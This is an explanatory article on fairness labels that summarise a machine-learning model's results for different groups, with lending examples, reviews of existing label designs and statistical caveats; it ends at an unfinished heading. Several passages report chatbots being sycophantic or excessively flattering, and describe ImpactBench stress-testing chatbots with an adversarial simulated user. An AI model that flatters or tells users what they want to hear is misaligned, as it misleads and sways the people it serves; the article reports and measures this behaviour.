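# Fairness nutrition labels: summarising how a machine-learning model performs for different groups

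## What a fairness label is and how it is supposed to work

A fairness nutrition label, or fairness label for short, is a brief, standardised summary of how a machine-learning model performs for different groups of people. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. The label's format comes from the Nutrition Facts panel on packaged food in the United States. It is intended for people who must decide whether to buy the model, deploy it or rely on its predictions, such as purchasing officers, hospital committees, employers, clinicians or regulators.

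Results by group matter because a model that performs well on average can still perform poorly for some people. *One Size Fits None* (2025), a paper on medical AI, says a model may do worse than its overall score suggests for older patients, people from certain ethnic groups and patients with a particular transplant. The paper recommends a document like the leaflet in a medicine box, with performance figures for each subgroup, an overview of the training data and a disclaimer wherever a group is probably underrepresented. It does not call for hospitals to discard every model that performs unevenly, since equal performance for everyone may be out of reach.

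A fairness label is a summary, short enough to read in a few minutes, that reports a model's results by group to someone who must make a decision about the model. It has a fixed format, with the same lines in the same order for every model, so that readers can compare labels easily. Something called a "nutrition label" may not have these features. MIT's *AI Nutrition Label*, for instance, rates chatbots by behaviour, such as creativity, harmful bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), rather than by results for different groups of people.

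### Neighbouring documents, and a hard case

Datasheets and audits are related to fairness labels. A datasheet describes where a model's training data came from, who collected it and whom it covers. This is useful background, but it cannot replace results showing how the model performs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a representative dataset neither guarantees an unbiased model nor is necessary for one, because developers can give some records more weight during training. A full audit is an investigation, and its report is as long as the findings require. An auditor may well produce the figures that later go on a label.

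Seals and warnings also differ from labels in that they make a judgement for the reader. In *Can Food Labeling Policy Advance Health Equity?* (2021), Greenthal and Sorscher described endorsement logos that appear only on the healthiest foods and warning signs that appear only on foods high in calories or unhealthful nutrients. The Nutrition Facts panel appears on nearly all foods and leaves the judgement to the shopper. Fung, Weil and colleagues drew much the same distinction in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), a study of American disclosure laws. They did not count a warning such as "fasten your seat belt" as transparency, because it gave the public the experts' judgement without the facts behind it. They accepted a rating only if the reader could see the underlying facts.

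*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI warning of this sort. It involved 2,610 people, some of whom saw a notice that their chatbot was sycophantic. Such a notice contains no results to compare. On a fairness label, the equivalent of a seal or a warning is a verdict, which states in words, a colour or a pass mark that the model is fair or unfair. A label may include a verdict, but it must also give results that people can compare.

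A label shows every reader the same page, unlike an interactive dashboard, where what readers see depends on what they select. *EARN Fairness* (2024) presents a dashboard in which a user picks an attribute such as age, looks at several fairness measures and can open the individual cases behind the numbers. Two members of the same purchasing committee could use it and see different figures.

The model card, as first proposed, is hard to distinguish from a fairness label. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany a trained model. The card would cover the model's purpose, data, performance and limits, with results for single groups and for intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes, such as women over 60. Its intended readers include organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology.

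A model card falls just outside the definition of a fairness label because it lacks a fixed format (and developers now also use the name for much longer documents). Mitchell and colleagues wanted readers to compare candidate models, but they also wrote that the sections "may be tailored depending on the model, context, and stakeholders". Developers can therefore choose their own groups and measures, and the cards of two competing products may have no line in common. If a regulator or a large buyer prescribed each line of the results table, that table would be a fairness label inside a model card.

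### From food packets to models

American nutrition labelling began as a mostly voluntary scheme. In 1973, according to the National Academies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribed a standard format but required it only for foods with an added nutrient or a nutritional claim. The *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* made labels compulsory for most packaged food. Makers had to state the serving size and the amounts of calories, fat, sodium, sugars and protein, among other things. The Act also ordered regulations that would let the public "readily observe and comprehend" the information and understand its relative significance in a whole day's diet. Separate rules allowed makers to describe a nutrient's level only in terms that the regulations defined. The Act thus separated the figures from judgements about them, and designers of fairness labels also have to consider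 this separation.

The FDA introduced the panel in 1993. Xaq Frohlich, author of a history of American food labelling, recounts that it was nearly called "Nutrition Guide" or "Nutrition Values" before a deputy commissioner proposed "Nutrition Facts", which sounded more neutral. The panel's contents also depended on choices. Officials almost set the reference diet at 2,350 calories a day, the recommended average for Americans aged four and over. They settled on 2,000 after health groups objected that the higher figure would encourage overeating, and because a round number was less likely to look like a personal target. A fairness label depends on similar choices, since someone has to pick the groups, the measures and the point of comparison.

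Splitting results by group has a separate history, partly in medicine. Mitchell and colleagues write that drugs developed through trials on men alone had led to overdosing in women, and that in 1998 the FDA required trial results to be broken down by groups such as age, race and gender.

The idea of adapting food labels to algorithms dates from August 2016, when the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the law professor Ellen Goodman called for labels on ranking algorithms, which order people or institutions for purposes such as credit, college admission and hiring. They argued in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers* (2016) that publishing an algorithm's formula is not enough for readers to understand its results. Their example scores computer science departments on faculty size (with a weight of 0.2), publication count (0.3) and students' average admission-test score (0.5). Someone who read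 only the formula would conclude that test scores matter most and size matters least. But size decides which departments rank highest, because test scores are nearly identical across the departments, while size varies enormously and rises with publication count.

Their second argument was that the vendor should provide the information. Audits and reverse engineering leave the work of finding it to people outside the company, who may not know what to look for. The vendor can disclose it with far less effort. Stoyanovich and Goodman asked readers to imagine food makers refusing to list ingredients and leaving shoppers to test the products themselves.

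Their mock-up label compared the top ten departments with the full list, named the most influential attributes and showed how close the scores were, but it had no fairness panel. Two years later, *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ranking Facts, a working web version that tested whether the ranking was fair to chosen groups and displayed the verdict.

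In the same year, *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) applied the comparison with food to datasets. Stoyanovich and Howe extended it to models in general in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*. They wanted a label to be short and clear, support action, go beyond general statements, and allow comparison between related products, "implying a standard". They also wanted software to be able to read the label and carry it along with the data. One of their reasons was that a group can be well represented in each of two datasets but underrepresented after someone joins the datasets.

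By spring 2019, students at New York University were building such labels as coursework. Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019) describe the assignment in *Teaching Responsible Data Science*. Students compare an automated decision system's accuracy across subpopulations, then choose a fairness measure and justify the choice. The result is close to a fairness label as the term is used here, except that each team designed its own label.

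### A lending example and the basic terms

As a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model to assess 1,000 loan applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and approves everyone the model predicts will repay. Of these applicants, 480 in group A and 80 in group B would repay a loan. Because the model is sometimes wrong, the lender may approve or reject people who would repay, and approve or reject people who wouldn't, which gives four possible outcomes.

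| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would repay, and the model approves (true positive) | 384 | 64 |
| Would repay, but the model rejects (false negative) | 96 | 16 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves (false positive) | 64 | 24 |
| Would not repay, and the model rejects (true negative) | 256 | 96 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 |

"Positive" here means only that the model predicts a particular outcome, in this case repayment. A positive prediction is good news for a borrower but bad news for a patient whose scan the model flags as cancer, so readers need to check what the model predicts before judging whether a high figure is good. The two kinds of error also harm different people. A false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, while a false positive costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot manage.

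Five measures come out of these counts:

- The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true. Here it is the share who would repay, whatever the model thinks of them.
- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here a loan.
- The true positive rate looks only at people for whom the outcome is true. It is the share of them the model identifies: of those who would repay, how many get a loan.
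- The false positive rate looks only at people for whom the outcome is false. It is the share of them the model wrongly flags as true: of those who would not repay, how many get a loan anyway.
- Predictive value starts from the model's decision. Among the people it flags as positive, it is the share for whom the outcome is true: of those with a loan, how many repay.

The last three are easy to confuse because they use some of the same counts but divide them by different totals. A gap is the difference in one measure between two groups, or between the best-served and worst-served groups. In this example some gaps are zero and others are not, so whether the lender looks even-handed depends on which measures the label includes.

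The example also assumes that the lender knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A real lender cannot observe this, so two of the four rows would have to rely on estimates.

### The argument for labels, in five premises

Supporters of fairness labels expect them to benefit people whom a model would otherwise have served badly. Fung and colleagues described how disclosure is meant to work as an "action cycle" in which a law produces new information, users take it in and change what they do, and the organisations that disclosed it notice and respond. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, called the cycle demanding and observed that many policies do not complete it. The argument for fairness labels depends on five premises.

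1. The figures are sound and published.
2. The intended reader opens the label.
3. The reader understands it.
4. The reader chooses or uses the model differently as a result.
5. The change benefits the people affected.

The argument fails if any of its five premises fails, so it is weaker than each premise looks on its own. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

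Fairness labels can be inaccurate, as food labels have been. Shen and colleagues report that random samples in 1994 led the FDA to conclude that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that federal agencies later stopped checking labels by random sampling. A laboratory can check a food label by testing the product, but checking a lender's fairness label requires access to the model and to applicants' records.

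The second premise depends heavily on where and when people see the information. Los Angeles restaurants display hygiene grades in the window, where customers see them while choosing a place to eat. Few patients see hospital safety report cards while choosing a hospital, and Fung and colleagues cite surveys in which most patients ignored them and relied on their doctors, family and friends. In the same paper, they say that most American shoppers did not know what "calorie" or "protein" meant, and "false positive rate" is hardly easier to understand.

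A reader can also understand a label and not act on it. In the 2026 chatbot experiment, warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the system but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. If every vendor's model has the same gap, comparing labels will not help a buyer find a better one, but the buyer could still use the model differently, for example by having staff review its rejections in group B.

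The fifth premise gets the least attention, and it may be the hardest to establish. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If shoppers read the panel and switch to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. The lender's label could fail in a similar way, because two managers could read it correctly and respond in opposite ways. One might notice that group B gets loans less often and approve more of its applicants, including some who will default. The other might notice that approved applicants in group B repay less often and tighten the rules for that group.

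A label can also produce the same benefit before any reader acts on it. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases*, supporters of the 1990 Act hoped to influence manufacturers as well as shoppers. Frohlich thinks the panel's greatest effect may have been to make companies reformulate their products. A model vendor might likewise narrow a performance gap between groups before publishing it. But this separate argument assumes that the vendor expects somebody to look at the figures and care.

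## What existing labels contain

The figures a vendor publishes depend on the label's design, and existing designs have little in common. Ranking Facts, a 2018 web tool, gives verdicts on ranked lists. A label proposed in 2024 for gun-violence research has a row of figures for every demographic group. A 2020 label for hospital clinicians has almost no room for results by group. The last two are both called Model Facts, but different teams designed them.

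### Ranking Facts and its three tests

Yang and colleagues built Ranking Facts for any table of people or things that someone wants to put in order. The user uploads a table, chooses the attributes that count towards the score, gives each one a weight and names at least one attribute, such as sex, as sensitive. The tool then produces six panels on five subjects:

- The recipe panel lists the attributes in the scoring formula and their weights.
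- The ingredients panel lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not the formula includes them.
- The stability panel shows how easily a small change in the data or the weights would reorder the list. In the paper's example, the tool fits a line to the scores in rank order and treats a slope of 0.25 or less as unstable, because neighbours on the list then have nearly the same score.
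- The fairness panel gives the results of three tests for each value of the sensitive attribute.
- Diversity takes up the last two panels, with pie charts of the groups in the top ten and in the full list.

Each fairness test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this unfavourable to the group if the ranking were fair. When the p-value is low enough, the panel displays "unfair".

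The proportion test compares a group's share of the top places with its share of the whole list. If half of all applicants are women, about half of those invited to interview should be women. The order within the top places does not affect the result.

The pairwise test depends on the order of the ranking. It estimates how often a member of the protected group (the group a law or policy aims to shield from disadvantage) ranks above someone outside it. If group membership had nothing to do with rank, this would happen about half the time. Yang and colleagues were still developing this test when they published the tool.

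The third test, FA\*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), checks the top result, the top two, the top three and so on down the list, because recruiters may stop reading at different points. When Zehlike and colleagues searched for economists on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries, women made up 27% of the top 40 results but only 10% of the top ten.

*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) shows the difference between making a list proportional overall and making it proportional at every point, using an example of eight university applicants, four of them women. The university interviews the top four in order, and three of them are men. Replacing one man with a woman makes the four proportional as a group, but the first two interviewees are still men. To make the list proportional at every point, the university must also move a woman into second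 place.

FA\*IR is more lenient than that, because it allows for chance. Suppose that 30% of a pool is protected, and treat each place in the top ten as an independent draw with a 30% chance of going to a protected person. The probability that none of the ten is protected is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028.

With a 10% significance level, the test fails any result whose p-value is 0.1 or less, so a top ten with no protected members fails. The probability of having either zero or one is

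0.028 + (10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹) = 0.149,

which is above 0.1. A top ten with one protected member therefore passes the check at position ten, even though the pool's composition would lead one to expect three.

That person's position matters too, because the same calculation applies higher up the list. The top six can all be unprotected (0.7⁶ = 0.118), but the top seven cannot (0.7⁷ = 0.082), so the one protected member must be in seventh place or higher. XING's top ten copywriters, with a single woman in seventh place, would only just pass. The list would fail if the required share were 40%, because at least one of the first five would then have to be a woman.

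A verdict of "fair" means only that the test found too little evidence of unfairness. If 20% of the pool is protected, a top ten with no protected members still passes, because random selection would produce one about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). A reader who sees "fair" on a label would probably not expect that.

These calculations leave out a correction for repeated testing. Each extra check gives a fair ranking another chance to fail by bad luck. The correction hardly matters in the 30% example, because a ranking passes all ten checks if at least one of the first seven people is protected, and a fair ranking fails about 8% of the time. If half the pool is protected, the minimums are one in the first four, two in the first seven and three in the first nine, and a fair ranking fails about 13% of the time. For a list of 1,000, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues had to lower the significance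 level of each check from 0.1 to about 0.01 to keep the overall failure rate at 10%.

Ranking Facts could test only attributes with two values. It could compare men with women, but to test for racial bias, a user first had to merge all races into two categories. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) later went further by considering rankings with two protected groups. A more basic limit is that all three tests use only people's positions in the ranking. They could show that a lender ranks group B low, but they don't take into account whether the people it ranked high repaid.

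### Figures for each group

*Nutrition Facts, Drug Facts, and Model Facts* (Zhu, Cukier and Richardson, 2024) presents a label for people with no technical training, including those affected by a model's predictions. The label must fit on one page and take only a few minutes to read. It starts with a one-sentence statement of the model's purpose, the type of model, and the dates of its training and test data. It then gives overall accuracy, results by demographic group, and warnings like those on non-prescription medicines. For example, a warning might say that the model was trained on urban shootings and should not be relied on in rural areas without further checks.

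For each group, the label has three figures:

- the group's share of the test data
- the model's accuracy for the group
- the distribution of the target, meaning the thing the model predicts. For a yes-or-no prediction this is the group's base rate, and for a quantity it is the mean and standard deviation.

The template has five categories for race, six for gender and five for age, and developers can add others. The age bands go from "<17" to "18-24", so 17-year-olds have no row. The template has no rows for intersectional groups and no verdict on whether the model is fair. If developers have no data on a group, they must say so on the label.

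The accuracy section has two scores. The "optimized score" is the one developers used to train and tune the model. The "standard score" is the conventional one for that type of model, so readers can compare products whose developers tuned them differently. Zhu and colleagues suggest plain accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, when the two outcomes are about equally common. When one outcome is rare, they suggest F1, which combines predictive value and the true positive rate and is low if either is low.

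The two scores can give very different impressions. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts which Californians will die by firearm suicide within a year of a handgun transaction, using almost five million records. Its optimized score, an AUC of 0.8, looks respectable, but its F1 is 0.067. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not. When an outcome is this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones even if the model ranks people fairly well.

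Zhu and colleagues give a faulty reason for preferring F1 here, which is that a model could get a high AUC by putting everyone in the majority class. Such a model would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. Its accuracy would be high when the outcome is rare, which is a good reason to avoid accuracy in those cases.

The label also shows how much the model improves on a simpler baseline, but the developer chooses the baseline. For a police tool that identifies people at high risk of involvement in gun violence, Zhu and colleagues used the worst-performing alternative in the published evaluation. The tool performed 10% better than that baseline, and the improvement would have been smaller against a stronger one.

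Neither of Zhu and colleagues' two worked examples has figures by group. The evaluation of the police tool covered 237,232 people but included no demographic breakdown, although the police department had the data. The suicide study broke down its data by race, gender and age, but in a different format. Zhu and colleagues coloured the cells to show whether the information was missing, unknown or probably available, so a purchaser could at least see that nobody had published the figures.

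The lending example from the previous section is easier to fill in. The model's accuracy is 80%. A baseline that predicted repayment for everyone would be right 56% of the time, so the label would show an improvement of 43%. The demographic section would look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of test data | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Would repay (the target) | 60% | 40% |

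The template has no line for selection rates, which are central to New York City's audits of hiring software. Readers would therefore not learn that the lender approves 56% of group A and only 44% of group B, and most would find the equal accuracy figures reassuring.

Another problem with the accuracy line is that Zhu and colleagues want developers to report the score the model was optimized for, not the standard one. If the lender had tuned its model on F1, the line would show 0.83 for group A and 0.76 for group B, so the same predictions would now show a gap. A rival lender's label might use a different score. Using the standard score for every group would solve this.

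### A label for the clinician at the bedside

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicted, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team wanted it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care and palliative treatment. During planning, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. This question about possible misuse led to the clinical Model Facts label.

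One model for pneumonia patients learned that people with asthma were less likely to die. They survived more often because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

The one-page label gives the model's name, version and hospital, a summary, how the model calculates risk, its performance, directions for use, warnings and links to further information. Much of it is about when to use the model and when not to. The example label is for a model that calculates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its warnings are to use the model only where someone has evaluated it, not to use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis or, without further evaluation, in intensive care, and not to let it assign treatment automatically. A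 hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with results from its own patients.

None of the main sections concerns demographic groups. Sendak and colleagues mention the demographic make-up of the training and evaluation data only as something clinicians may need to know. The current template, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has more on fairness. The institute explains in *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* that it added fields to match a federal rule on health software, which requires information called source attributes.

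The performance table in the 2025 template has a row for each cohort, a set of patients from a particular place or period. The cohorts are the training patients, several local sets, patients elsewhere and the target population. The columns include the base rate, AUC, the predictive value when the model catches 60% of cases, and the true positive rate when the predictive value is 20%. The last column is useful to clinicians because it shows what share of cases the model would catch if staff accepted four false alarms for every correct one. AUC is less useful, and Sendak and colleagues themselves had argued in 2020 that it gives a clinician who receives an alert nothing to act on.

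The separate fairness fields are descriptive. Developers list any sensitive attributes the model uses, summarise what they did to reduce fairness risks at each stage from procurement onwards, and describe how they monitor the fairness of the model and of the treatment it prompts. A hospital could complete these fields without publishing the model's true positive rate for women or for Black patients.

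### The three designs compared

| | Ranking Facts (2018) | Model Facts for gun-violence research (2024) | Clinical Model Facts (2020, updated 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Users of a ranking, regulators and the public | The public, policymakers and people the model affects | Clinicians who use the model |
| Groups | Two values of an attribute that the user chooses | Race, gender and age, with room for more | Patients by place and period, with no demographic rows |
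| Measures | Three tests of position in the ranking | Share of test data, accuracy and base rate | Base rate, AUC, predictive value and true positive rate |
| Verdict | Yes, for each test | No | No |
| Main omission | Whether the ranking was right about people | Selection rates and the two kinds of error | Any required result by demographic group |

The 2024 design is the most useful of the three for a purchaser comparing products, since it has the same demographic rows for every model. But its single accuracy figure is a serious weakness, because a model could be equally accurate for two groups while rejecting too many good borrowers in one and approving too many bad ones in the other. The clinical label separates false alarms from missed cases, and its performance table would become a fairness label if it had rows for demographic groups within each cohort.

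Both Model Facts papers presented their layouts as proposals that still needed testing with readers, but Duke's label has gone into use. *Accelerating health system innovation*, a 2023 account of the institute's work, describes making Model Facts sheets for its machine-learning projects.

### When there is no single decision to score

All three designs are meant for a system that does one job, such as ranking applicants or predicting sepsis. A general chatbot helps people with homework, legal problems and their health, so there is no single outcome to check its answers against. It therefore has no base rate, true positive rate or selection rate.

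In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026), Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues argue that chatbots need a nutrition label. Researchers mostly publish test results in leaderboards and technical papers, which parents, teachers, clinicians and policymakers are unlikely to consult when deciding whether to adopt a system. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that model cards do not fill this gap because developers write them, focus on technical performance and follow no common standard for effects on people.

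ImpactBench scores behaviour instead of predictions. Each of its 809 criteria describes something a chatbot should do, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, or should avoid, such as excessive flattery. One AI model plays a user for up to six turns and tries to make the chatbot fail. Another reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten chatbots tested showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time.

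The resulting label gives letter grades. In the published example, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- overall and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, although their scores are close, at 0.71 and 0.69. The label also grades separate behaviours, and readers can look up the criteria and scenarios behind these grades on the accompanying website. Bias gets a single grade, which is a B- for Luna and a B for Sonnet. This grade summarises how well each chatbot avoided biased behaviour in the tests, but does not show whether the chatbot serves one group of users worse than another.

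The benchmark contains some results by group, because every scenario has one version with a teenage user and one with an adult. On average, the chatbots avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults. But they scored 26.7 points lower with teenagers on one criterion, offering small steps for users to try on their own. A chatbot's fairness label could have a column for each age group and a row for each kind of behaviour. It would also need many more conversations. On the desirable behaviours related to emotional dependence, the chatbots scored 66.7% with adults and 58.9% with teenagers, but each chatbot had only nine conversations per age group on those criteria.

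Even a well-measured gap would be harder to interpret than one in lending. The teenage and adult versions differ in more than age, because the researchers adapted the user's circumstances and some of the conversation to fit. The judgements are also less certain than in lending, where a lender can usually establish whether a borrower repaid. On the four ImpactBench criteria that several experts rated, the automated judge disagreed with most of the experts in about one case in six. Any two experts agreed only 44% of the time on whether a chatbot had helped a user to learn step by step.

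## Which groups to report, and how certain the figures are

ImpactBench's designers chose to compare teenagers with adults. Anyone who designs a fairness label must likewise choose which attributes to report, where to divide a continuous one such as age, whether to combine attributes, and how to treat people with no recorded value for an attribute. These choices determine how many people each figure is based on, and so how far a decision maker can trust it.

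### Choosing attributes and dividing age

Sometimes a law names the attributes, as New York City's hiring law does with sex and race or ethnicity. Otherwise the choice often depends on which attributes the data includes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested spending predictions on a million synthetic customer records from Mastercard. It used three categories for gender, seven for ethnicity and two for age, split at 40, so its results don't show how well the predictions work for disabled customers.

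Software can also search for badly served groups instead of starting from a list. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports such a search on a model that detects enlarged hearts. It found 15 groups, with accuracy from 61% to 92%, though some of that range may reflect how common the condition was in each group. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15, compared with 8 of 17 groups defined by recorded attributes. Searching helps a developer find faults, but the groups may have no everyday name and will vary from model to model, so two labels might have no rows in common. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, also warn against choosing groups after seeing the results and then testing those same groups for significance, since one of them will look bad by luck if there are enough to choose from.

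Reporting results by age also requires deciding how to group ages. *Fair Enough?* (2023) lists several options, including a group for every year of age, three bands with cuts at 30 and 60, and bands based on how people live. The choice can change whether a model looks biased. Suppose a lender's model approves 240 of the 300 applicants under 40 who would repay, a true positive rate of 80%. If 50 of those 300 are under 25 and the model approves only 30 of them, the rate for the youngest applicants is 60%, but a label with a single cut at 40 would still show 80%. A different cut may hide other gaps. *Fair Forests* (2017) notes that a model trained to treat people on either side of 25 alike could still discriminate within nearby ranges such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30.

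A newer method, *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), checks age without first dividing it into bands. It sorts people by age and keeps a running total of how far each person's prediction error is from the average error. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model predicts too low for a range of ages, the total moves steadily in one direction, and it is furthest from zero at the age where the model's behaviour changes. A second version of the test looks for ages at which the errors become more scattered. The distinction between consistent and scattered errors matters in essay marking, for instance, where software might mark non-native speakers consistently low or might mark some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. A label still needs fixed bands so that buyers can compare products, but a regulator could use this test to choose the bands, and a vendor could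 use it to check that the bands don't hide important differences.

### Combining attributes

A model can look even by sex and by race and still fail one intersectional group. In this constructed example, the figures show how many of the people who would repay a loan get one:

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 30 of 50 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| White | 210 of 250 (84%) | 390 of 500 (78%) | 600 of 750 (80%) |
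| Black and white | 240 of 300 (80%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |

A label with separate rows for each sex and each race would show 80% in all four rows. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one party.

Something similar happened with a real model that screens for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2023) compared a version that used patients' sex and age group with one that did not. Using this information cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The rise for young men is hard to interpret because there were only 49 of them, so 2.8 points amounts to one or two people.

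Groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. The test set in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) had 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 of the women were over 80, and 6 of those were Hispanic. Combining sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gave 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 possible groups in a European audit that covers three attributes with two values each, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, but not age.

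A label has no room for 2,592 rows. A workable compromise is to require a short list of combinations, such as sex by race, and to finalise the list before anyone sees the results.

### People whose group is unknown or inferred

Many organisations lack the data to fill in even the simple rows. Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024), in *FAIIR*, tested software that tags the issues young people raise with a Canadian crisis text line. Only 17% of service users had completed the optional demographic survey, so the results by group leave out most of them, and those who completed it may differ from the rest.

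The simplest remedy is to add a row for "unknown", which at least shows how many people are missing from the other rows. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's evaluation of software that handles requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance. The company kept "Unknown" as a category when adjusting for patients' characteristics, then repeated the analysis without the patients in that category. The conclusions for sex, age and socioeconomic status did not change.

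A vendor can also calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a lender approved 64 of the 80 repayers it knows are in group B, and 10 of another 20 repayers whose group is unknown. If, of those 20, only the 10 rejected people belong to group B, the true positive rate for B is 64 out of 90, or 71%. If only the 10 approved people do, it is 74 out of 90, or 82%. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) applies similar reasoning where a company holds the outcomes and a public source holds the demographics, by working out every combination consistent with both.

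American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except on mortgage applications, so regulators and researchers guess it, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines how common the applicant's surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

Wrong guesses about which group people belong to mix the groups. In the lending example, the selection rate is 56% for group A and 44% for group B. Suppose the lender has to infer each applicant's group, and the method correctly places 90% of the 800 people in A and 80% of the 200 in B. The inferred group B then contains 160 people from B and 80 from A, so a third of its members belong to A. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the selection rate is 48% in the inferred group B and 55% in the inferred group A. The gap falls from 12 percentage points to 7. The impact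 ratio, which divides the lower selection rate by the higher, rises from 0.79 to 0.87. This puts it above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, even though the lender's decisions haven't changed.

But the mistakes are often related to the outcome, and they can then make a gap look larger. People from B who live in mostly-A areas are more likely to be misclassified as A. If they are also richer than others in B, the applicants left in the inferred group B are poorer, and the lender approves them less often. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred race with the race that North Carolina voters had reported, using car insurance premiums by postal area. Using inferred race shrank some disparities and enlarged others. Earlier mortgage studies reviewed in the paper also found errors in both directions.

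*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) argues that inferred attributes are valuable despite their errors, since the alternative may be no estimate at all. That seems reasonable for an internal check that decides where to look more closely, but inferred attributes are a weak basis for a published figure. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equal treatment of inferred groups does not guarantee equal treatment of the real ones. A label that uses inferred groups should mark them as inferred in the row itself and show how often the inference method is right for each group.

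### How much the figures could move by chance

Even if the lender recorded every applicant's group correctly, its results would come from one batch of 1,000 applicants, and another batch would give somewhat different figures. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value about 95% of the time. For a rate p measured on n people, the usual approximation extends this far on each side:

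1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The lender's true positive rates of 80% are calculated from the 480 people in group A and the 80 in group B who would repay. Splitting group B evenly by sex and three age bands would leave about 13 repayers in each of the six subgroups.

| | Repayers | True positive rate | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 480 | 80% | about 4 points |
| Group B | 80 | 80% | about 9 points |
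| One-sixth of group B | about 13 | 80% | about 21 points |

So the gap of zero between A and B is also uncertain. Its interval runs from about 9 points in favour of A to 9 points in favour of B. The range in the last row goes past 100%, which is impossible, because the approximation is unreliable for small groups. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use, never goes past 100%. If the model approved 10 of 13 repayers, the Wilson interval would run from 50% to 92%.

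The impact ratio of 0.79 is just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, and its 95% interval is about 0.66 to 0.93. The whole interval lies below 1, which suggests that the lender approves group B less often. But the interval includes 0.8, so we can't tell from this sample whether the ratio is below the threshold. If the ratio stayed the same, the lender would need results for around 87,000 applicants for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

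Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They propose testing whether chance could plausibly explain a gap, and they calculate the smallest group in which any result could count as evidence. Both answers depend on how common rejection is. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it would have to reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 for the test to find discrimination. If it rejects 90% of applicants, as an employer with many candidates might, the group must have at least 35 members, so the employer could reject everyone in a group of 34 without the test finding discrimination.

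### Why the largest gap grows with the number of groups

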